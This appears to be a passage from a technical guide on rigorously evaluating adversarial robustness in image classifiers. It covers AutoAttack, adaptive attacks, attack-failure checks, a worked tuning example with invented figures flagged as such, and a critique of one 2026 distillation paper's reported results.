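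These drops changed the ranking as well as the scores. Among the CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8/255, the two highest published robust accuracies were 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack reduced them to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much older PGD-AT model.

Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images, so not every point of difference is due to a weak attack, but using a subset cannot explain drops of 30 points. The robust accuracy of the standard methods fell much less, by 3.00 points for Mądry and colleagues' model and 3.35 for the TRADES model of Zhang and colleagues. The large drops were mostly in models that departed further from standard adversarial training, so a tuner should expect a moderate fall for a plain PGD-AT model and be more suspicious of results from an unusual loss function.

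Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. Many later papers treat it as the only one.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed specifically for the defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen published defences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas, and circumvented all of them. Almost all of the papers that proposed these defences had already included an adaptive evaluation. Such evaluations had gone from nearly absent in 2017 to nearly universal by 2020, but many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

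For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and code and wrote down hypotheses about why the defence might fail. They then built a loss with useful gradients, chose a method to optimise it, and repeated the process using what they had learned. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques.

They stress that the loss must be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Otherwise, even a perfect optimiser can end at an image that does not fool the model. The training attacks in TRADES and RSLAD ignore the label, so they have this flaw when used as tests.

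They also found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak against the new component. Several papers had claimed that such combinations were stronger than either part alone.

An attack designed for a particular defence can lower accuracy further than standard attacks do. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can therefore make the output jump, so the gradient at a single point is almost meaningless. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points near the image and followed the gradient of that average. Accuracy fell to 9%, compared with 67% in a rerun of the original evaluation, 35% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 28% under APGD with the DLR loss.

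A plain adversarially trained network has no extra component to attack, so PGD on the network targets the whole defence. The tuner can still adapt the attack to the training loss by considering how the network could lower that loss without becoming more robust. For GAIRAT, multiplying the logits by 10 was enough of an adaptation. An attack with many restarts is the natural check for losses that pair clean and attacked outputs.

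Similarly, several defences for language models looked strong against fixed sets of attacks but failed once researchers adapted their attacks to each defence.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy they used would have broken all thirteen defences. This is good evidence against relying on any fixed tool, but weaker evidence against using a program that reads each defence's paper and code and writes a new attack for it.

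*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could produce images that defeat a defence, given its description and code. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 tidy versions from a self-study course. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real ones broke 21%. Adding a published attack on the defence to the agent's instructions made no significant difference.

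The results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, but they show that success on clean exercise code can greatly overstate success on research code. An agent is worth trying on a chosen model because a successful attack is easy to verify by classifying the images. A failed attempt, like any other failed attack, doesn't prove that the model is robust.

Carlini and colleagues included only a few forms of adversarial training in the benchmark. They argue that its dozens of variants differ in ways that matter for training but not for evaluation, so an attack that works on one would probably work on the others. That is a reasonable default assumption when tuning loss weights. GAIRAT is an exception, because the attack that revealed its weakness made PGD-AT look more robust.

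### Checking that the attack itself works

A held-out attack can also fail because of its code or settings. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. They scored each attack by its robust accuracy at every size of change, from zero up to the size ε₀ at which the best attacks combined leave no image correct:

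optimality = (B − area under this attack's curve) / (B − area under the best combined curve)

B is the clean accuracy times ε₀, so a clean accuracy of 0.9 and an ε₀ of 20 give B = 18. If an attack has an area of 7.2 and the best combined curve has an area of 6, the attack scores (18 − 7.2)/(18 − 6) = 10.8/12 = 90%.

No attack reached 100%. Targeted APGD came closest for the usual threat model on CIFAR-10, with 97.6%. The next-best attacks scored slightly lower, and none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

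Versions of the same attack differed from one another far more than the leading attacks did. When changes were limited by their total size across all pixels (the ℓ1 norm), APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code but about 26% in the ART software library. ART used five restarts by default where the original used one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller changes. With more passes, the drop would presumably be smaller. On ImageNet with the usual threat model, the original code scored only 39.1%, while the AdvLib library, which uses the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy, scored 97%.

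Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise auditing an attack's implementation before using it. One quick audit is to run the attack on a public model whose robust accuracy under that attack is known. If APGD with cross-entropy gives a robust accuracy well above 44.75% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, something is wrong with the code or the settings.

Gupta and colleagues checked their PGD results with Pintor and colleagues' indicators of attack failure, which test for faults in the attack's run on the model under test.

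| Indicator | Warning sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later, harmless image | Keep the best image found |
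| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total progress | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack defeats a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

As an example of incomplete optimisation, suppose an attack lowers its objective from 2.0 to 0.5 in the first 90 steps and to 0.4 in the last ten. Those ten steps account for 0.1 of the total decrease of 1.6, or about 6%, so the attack needed more steps. Silent success is a simple programming error, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries.

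At least one indicator raised a warning for each of seven defences whose published evaluations were known to be wrong, or that added a detector. The fix was sometimes simple. One ensemble defence's robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when PGD took 100 steps instead of 10. An ordinary adversarially trained model, also at 48%, triggered no warning.

Pintor and colleagues then attacked six models with strong published results, and the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That seems too strong, since the warning shows that an attack can get stuck but doesn't estimate how far off the score is. They also caution that the absence of warnings from the indicators does not prove that a model is robust.

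### Minimum-norm ensembles and the state of RobustBench

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) proposed ensembles of minimum-norm attacks as an alternative to AutoAttack. These attacks look for the smallest change to an image that flips the model's label for it, so one run gives robust accuracy for every limit on the size of the change. To build the ensembles, Scionis and colleagues started with a pool of such attacks and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever one raised average optimality most per extra pass. They did this using 17 models and tested the ensembles on 13 others. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the ensembles had not merely adapted to the first group.

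With 12,000 passes per image, the ensemble for the usual threat model matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 held-out models. The largest gain in optimality was just under one point, and on one CIFAR-10 model optimality rose from 99.00% to 99.78%. AutoAttack gives a result for only one limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits and drew straight lines between the results. This approximation could account for some of the smallest differences. About 8,700 of the ensemble's 12,000 passes went to restarts, which suggests that new starting points are a good use of extra compute.

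This ensemble is a practical held-out test for a tuner who has ranked models by AutoAttack, because it searches differently and played no part in the selection. AutoAttack also did well in the results, reaching at least 98.2% optimality on all 30 models under the usual threat model. Two of these models came from groups whose models Pintor and colleagues had flagged. AutoAttack missed little on them despite the warnings, scoring 99.50% and 98.64% against the ensemble's 99.63% and 99.74%. It did worse when the limit applied to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, falling to 93.67% on one ImageNet model.

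Scionis and colleagues also object to ranking models at a single perturbation limit, because two models' curves can cross. Under the usual threat model, however, they observed only one pair of curves that crossed above the standard limit. A tuner who needs robustness only at 8/255 can rank models at that limit.

RobustBench still ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation limits. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust of the 98 has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. The newest of the 98 date from 2024, so ranking first among them would not show that a method beats work from the last two years. Many of these models also come from researchers who could check their AutoAttack score during development, so AutoAttack is less of a held-out test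 than it was in 2020.

Pintor and colleagues note that the leaderboard also flags a model as doubtful if Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks do. A tuner can look for the same warning sign during a search.

### Attacks outside the threat model

All the attacks so far stay within the limit in the original claim. If a paper claims 50% robust accuracy when pixel values shift by up to 8/255, and a new attack within that limit reduces accuracy to 40%, the claim is wrong. If an attack shifts pixel values by 16/255 or rotates the image, and accuracy falls to 10%, the claim may still be true.

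Lee and colleagues tested IGDM under both kinds of attack. For the second kind, they used OODRobustBench, a benchmark that includes six attacks not used in training the models. One changes an image's colours, and another moves its pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. The table gives robust accuracies for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-100, assuming both tests used the same teacher (BDM-AT).

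| Base method | AutoAttack, without IGDM (%) | AutoAttack, with IGDM (%) | Unseen attacks, without IGDM (%) | Unseen attacks, with IGDM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 24.77 | 28.79 | 14.91 | 17.36 |
| RSLAD | 26.76 | 29.78 | 16.46 | 18.53 |
| AdaAD | 28.06 | 30.32 | 17.32 | 18.65 |

The ARD student with IGDM scores 11 points lower under the unseen attacks than under AutoAttack. This is consistent with its AutoAttack figure, which covers only changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, whereas recolouring an image can change many pixel values by far more. The gap also depends on how strongly each of the six attacks may alter the image, and would have been smaller at milder settings. The result would count against a broader claim, such as that IGDM protects a model from attacks in general.

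The comparison between methods is more useful here than the fall in accuracy. Lee and colleagues seem to have chosen α by AutoAttack accuracy, apparently without using the unseen attacks. Under those attacks, IGDM still improved all five distillation methods they tested, by 1.3 to 2.5 points, compared with 2.3 to 4.0 under AutoAttack. These gains make it less likely that the chosen values of α merely exploit a weakness in AutoAttack.

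## A tuning run worked through, and how to check a published one

Suppose a tuner wants to distil a robust WideResNet-34-10 teacher into a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, using ARD at temperature 1.

This example tunes the ratio w = α/(1−α), the weight on matching the teacher under attack relative to classifying clean images. It tries w = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with three seeds each. ARD's two coefficients, α and 1−α, add up to 1, so raising w does not scale up the whole loss, which would act like a higher learning rate. The accuracies are invented for illustration, but the compute figures follow from the procedure.

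### Decisions to write down before training

- **Threat model.** Each pixel value may shift by at most 8/255, and the attacker knows the network.
- **Fixed settings.** Everything except w stays the same. The 2026 study by Lee and Chung offers a typical recipe for such students: 200 epochs, batches of 128, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0002.
- **Ranking score.** The score of a weight is its average accuracy over three seeds under targeted APGD-DLR, on validation images.
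- **Near-ties.** The smallest w within one standard error of the best score wins.
- **Masked runs.** A run with masked gradients stays in its weight's average.
- **Final test.** The tuner names the held-out attack now and will publish its result even if it is disappointing.

The rule on masked runs matters because if one seed in three fails at some weight, anyone who later trains with that weight faces a similar risk. Dropping the failed run and averaging the other two would hide that risk.

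### The search

The tuner sets aside 5,000 training images for validation, 500 from each class, and trains all 15 students on the other 45,000. After each epoch, the tuner runs PGD-20 on 1,000 of the validation images, and keeps each student's checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack. The tuner then runs PGD-20 on all 5,000 validation images once for each of the 15 chosen checkpoints.

The next step is to check for masked gradients by running Square Attack on 500 validation images, with 500 queries per image. If accuracy is lower than under PGD-20, the gradients may be masked.

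| w | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Square minus PGD-20, lowest seed (points) | Targeted APGD-DLR, each seed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.2 | 50.4 | +7 | not run | – |
| 1 | 85.3 | 53.6 | +6 | 50.4, 49.7, 50.2 | 50.1 |
| 2 | 84.4 | 54.9 | +6 | 51.6, 50.9, 51.1 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 55.3 | +5 | 51.0, 51.8, 51.4 | 51.4 |
| 8 | 82.5 | 57.1 | −7 | 51.3, 51.5, 41.6 | 48.1 |

To make the shortlist, the tuner applies the stopping rule for two-stage ranking. After the tuner has tested four weights, the best average under the stronger attack is 51.4%. The fifth weight, 0.5, has 50.4% accuracy under PGD-20, so its average under the stronger attack cannot exceed the current best.

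w = 8, which ranked first under PGD-20, drops to fourth. Its three seeds scored 55.4%, 55.6% and 60.3% under PGD-20, and the 60.3% seed is the one with masked gradients.

### Deciding between near-ties

The remaining choice is between w = 4 and w = 2, which are 0.2 points apart. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, describes the usual rule, which is to take the simplest model whose performance is within one standard error of the best, but the caption of its example figure refers to one standard deviation. With three seeds, a standard deviation is 1.7 times as large as the standard error of the average, so researchers who use the rule should state which one they used.

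Three seeds per weight are too few for a reliable standard deviation, so it is better to pool the within-weight variance across several weights. For the nine runs at w = 1, 2 and 4, the pooled standard deviation is 0.37 points. The standard error of the difference between two three-seed averages is 0.37 × √(2/3), or about 0.3 points. The w = 2 average is within one standard error of the best, but the w = 1 average is not, so the tuner chooses w = 2. Clean accuracy is 1.1 points higher at w = 2 than at w = 4.

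"Simplest" needs a definition here. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (Chen and Yang, 2021) discusses the rule for regression, where it favours the most parsimonious model, but loss weights have no natural order of simplicity. Choosing the smallest w makes sense because it usually gives the highest clean accuracy, though choosing the setting that takes the least compute to train would also be reasonable. The rule can also give up a little real robustness, so someone who cares only about robust accuracy could fairly take w = 4, provided they decided beforehand to select on robust accuracy alone.

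### New seeds, the test set and the held-out attack

The tuner trains three new students at w = 2 with fresh seeds and chooses their checkpoints as before. The tuner then uses the test set for the first time, measuring clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20 and AutoAttack on all 10,000 images. Suppose the AutoAttack figures are 51.2%, 50.6% and 50.9%. The result to publish is their average, 50.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

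AutoAttack includes the targeted APGD-DLR attack used to rank the weights, so it is not a held-out attack in this run. The minimum-norm ensemble of Scionis and colleagues, run on 1,000 test images, can serve as one. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) offers a simpler option, the Probability Margin Attack. Like PGD, it takes signed gradient steps from random starting points, but its step size starts at 2ε, shrinks almost to zero along a cosine curve, and then repeats the cycle. If the training loss is unusual, an attack adapted to it is worth adding.

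If the held-out attack finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, the tuner reports the lower robust accuracy. Going back to w = 4 at this point would mean using the test set to select the model.

### What each stage costs

A gradient pass here means one forward and one backward pass through the student, and a query means one forward pass. With PGD-10 training, each image takes ten gradient passes for the attack and two for the update, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image. One run therefore takes 45,000 × 200 × 12 = 108 million gradient passes.

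The computation AutoAttack needs can be estimated from its step counts. Croce and Hein give APGD-CE one run of 100 steps, targeted APGD-DLR and targeted FAB nine such runs each, and Square Attack 5,000 queries. An image that withstands all four attacks therefore takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. (Their introduction mentions five restarts for each gradient-based attack, which doesn't fit this description.) The TRADES model of Zhang and colleagues withstands AutoAttack on 5,308 test images, which gives 10.1 million backward passes, close to the 10.4 million that Liu and colleagues counted. The difference presumably comes from images that AutoAttack eventually broke.

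| Stage | Gradient passes (millions) | Queries (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Train 15 students | 1,620 | – |
| Choose their checkpoints with PGD-20 | 60 | – |
| PGD-20 on 5,000 validation images | 1.5 | – |
| Square Attack on 500 validation images | – | up to 3.8 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR on 12 students | 30 | – |
| Train three new students and choose checkpoints | 336 | – |
| PGD-20 and AutoAttack on the test set | 30 | 76 |
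| Minimum-norm ensemble on 1,000 test images | 18 | – |
| Total | about 2,100 | about 80 |

Training accounts for 93% of the gradient passes, ranking the shortlist with a strong attack for 1.4%, and the masking check for less than 0.1%. The table excludes the teacher's forward passes, one per image per epoch. Each takes longer than a student forward pass because the teacher is a larger network.

### What a PGD search on the test set would have chosen

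A common shortcut is to train on all 50,000 images, run PGD-20 on the test set after every epoch, and keep the highest score. With the same 15 runs, this shortcut would select the masked student at w = 8. The reported PGD-20 accuracy would be about 60%, compared with 55% for w = 2, but the w = 8 student's accuracy under AutoAttack is about nine points lower than the w = 2 student's.

If that seed had not failed, the search would still have picked w = 8, because its student scored 55.6% under PGD-20. That student is about as robust as those at w = 2, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower.

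In this example, the choice of attack does more harm than the reuse of test images. Ranking with PGD-20 on validation images would also have selected the masked student, whereas ranking with targeted APGD-DLR on the test set would probably have selected w = 4, a good student with a slightly inflated score. The example is invented, but the masked TRADES run on CIFAR-100 had a gap of about the same size.

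The shortcut also saves no compute. Attacking all 10,000 test images after every epoch takes 600 million gradient passes over the 15 runs, which brings the shortcut's total to 2,400 million.

### A version for a small budget

Five cuts reduce the total to about 570 million gradient passes, just over a quarter of the full protocol. The table lists them in order, with each saving calculated after the cuts above it have been applied.

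| Cut | Saving (millions) | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| One seed per weight in the search | 1,140 | Lucky seeds and occasional masking are harder to notice, and the standard error of a difference rises from 0.3 to 0.5 points |
| PGD-5 instead of PGD-10 for training in the search | 225 | The best weight may differ when the final students train with PGD-10 |
| Two new students instead of three | 130 | The published average and its spread are less certain |
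| Checkpoint test every fifth epoch | 22 | A short peak in robust accuracy may go unnoticed |
| Held-out attack on 200 images | 10 | Only a large attack gap will be visible |

The second cut relies on the finding by Mendes and colleagues that configurations rank similarly when trained with fewer PGD steps. But their longest runs lasted 16 epochs, and their CIFAR-10 network was small. Their correlations may not hold for a 200-epoch run, where robust overfitting has time to set in.

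The tuner can't calculate a standard error from a search with only one seed, and has to use one from earlier runs or fix a tolerance in advance, such as half a percentage point.

Some cuts save almost no compute and should come last. Skipping Square Attack saves about a million queries but would let a model with masked gradients pass. Ranking on 1,000 validation images instead of 5,000 saves 10 million gradient passes but more than doubles the error from the choice of images. If compute is still short, trying only three weights makes more sense than dropping the strong attack.

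### What to report, and how to check it

A short paragraph is enough to let readers check a paper's tuning. If the paper leaves something out, readers can often work out part of the missing information from its tables.

1. **Which images chose the weight?** The paper should give the split and say when the test set came into use. If a row in the sweep matches the main results exactly, the sweep used the test images. Text and captions can also disagree. Brooks and colleagues write that they selected models by validation accuracy, but the caption of their results table can be read as saying that they used the test set.
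2. **Which attack ranked the candidates?** The paper should give the attack's settings and say whether a different attack chose the checkpoints.
3. **How many configurations did each method get?** The paper should list every value tried, including failed runs. Brooks and colleagues give enough detail for a count: up to 36 configurations for the simpler loss, and for DyART 15 short runs followed by ten long ones.
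4. **Is the score from the best or the last checkpoint?** Ideally the paper reports both.
5. **How many seeds are there?** The paper should say whether the figure is an average or the best run, and whether the seeds are new.
6. **Is the gain as large under AutoAttack as under PGD?** *Beyond Accuracy* found two training setups that seemed more robust under its combination of FGSM and PGD but no better under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant. The figures of Li and colleagues pass this check, since CGARD leads AdaAD by 0.30 points under PGD and by 0.44 under AutoAttack.
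7. **Where do the rivals' scores come from?** Numbers copied from other papers may come from different training lengths, teachers or checkpoint rules.

### One 2026 paper checked

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) builds on information bottleneck distillation (IBD), in which a student learns from a robust teacher's outputs and internal features. The paper adds a second teacher with ordinary training to recover clean accuracy. Its joint distillation (JD) method uses the outputs and features of both teachers, while double distillation (DD) uses only the outputs of the second one. A weight α, normally 0.9, divides the loss between attacked and clean images.

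| Question | Answer from the text |
|---|---|
| Images used for choosing | No validation split; the α = 0.9 rows of the sweep match the main results |
| Attack used for choosing | Unstated; the tables give four attacks |
| Configurations | Two training setups and three values of α for IBD, DD and JD alike |
| Checkpoint | Unstated, as are the learning rate and the number of epochs |
| Seeds | Unstated, and no spreads |
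| JD's gain over IBD in the main comparison | 0.08 points under PGD, 0.11 under AutoAttack |
| Rivals' scores | A new run for IBD; unstated for the others |

The linked code may fill some of these gaps. RSLAD's AutoAttack accuracy, 51.49%, is the same figure Zi and colleagues published, so at least that number may have been copied from their paper.

Takahashi and colleagues judge the methods by the harmonic mean of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, 2CR/(C + R). Near C = 84 and R = 52, one point of robust accuracy counts as much as 2.6 points of clean accuracy. They conclude that their methods consistently beat IBD on this measure when each method uses its best configuration, but the sweep of α in their appendix contradicts this for AutoAttack.

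| Method | α | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.85 | 83.65 | 52.07 | 64.19 |
| IBD | 0.9 | 83.62 | 51.78 | 63.96 |
| IBD | 0.95 | 83.19 | 51.76 | 63.81 |
| JD | 0.85 | 84.34 | 51.73 | 64.13 |
| JD | 0.9 | 84.02 | 51.89 | 64.16 |
| JD | 0.95 | 83.48 | 51.63 | 63.79 |

The main comparison uses α = 0.9 for every method, which is JD's best value but not IBD's. At α = 0.85, IBD is ahead of every JD student on both AutoAttack accuracy and the harmonic mean. But with one run each, the standard error of a difference in AutoAttack accuracy is about 0.4 points, and the best students of the two methods are only 0.18 apart, so the sweep can't show which method, or which of the three values of α, is better.

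Recalculating the harmonic means turns up two more problems. RSLAD's should be 63.67, but the table has 62.91, the value for ARD in the row above. This makes JD's lead over RSLAD look like 1.25 points when it is about 0.5. In one of the two training setups, DD's harmonic means imply an AutoAttack accuracy of about 51.8%, but the other table has 51.40%. If the numbers come from two separate runs, the gap suggests that repeated runs vary by more than most of the differences under discussion.

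The evidence for a gain in clean accuracy is much stronger. JD's clean accuracy is 0.77 points higher than IBD's in one training setup, 0.76 higher in the other, and 1.2 higher on CIFAR-100. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 0.08 points higher in the first setup, 0.39 lower in the second, and 0.25 lower on CIFAR-100. These results fit the abstract's more modest claim that a second teacher improves clean accuracy while robust accuracy stays about the same.

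A fairer test would train IBD at α = 0.85 and JD at α = 0.9 with three new seeds each. IBD takes 260 minutes per run and JD about 1.5 times as long, so the six runs would need about 33 hours on the GPU that Takahashi and colleagues used. Those runs would probably be enough to confirm the gain in clean accuracy, but not to tell which method is more robust if the true difference is as small as 0.18 points.
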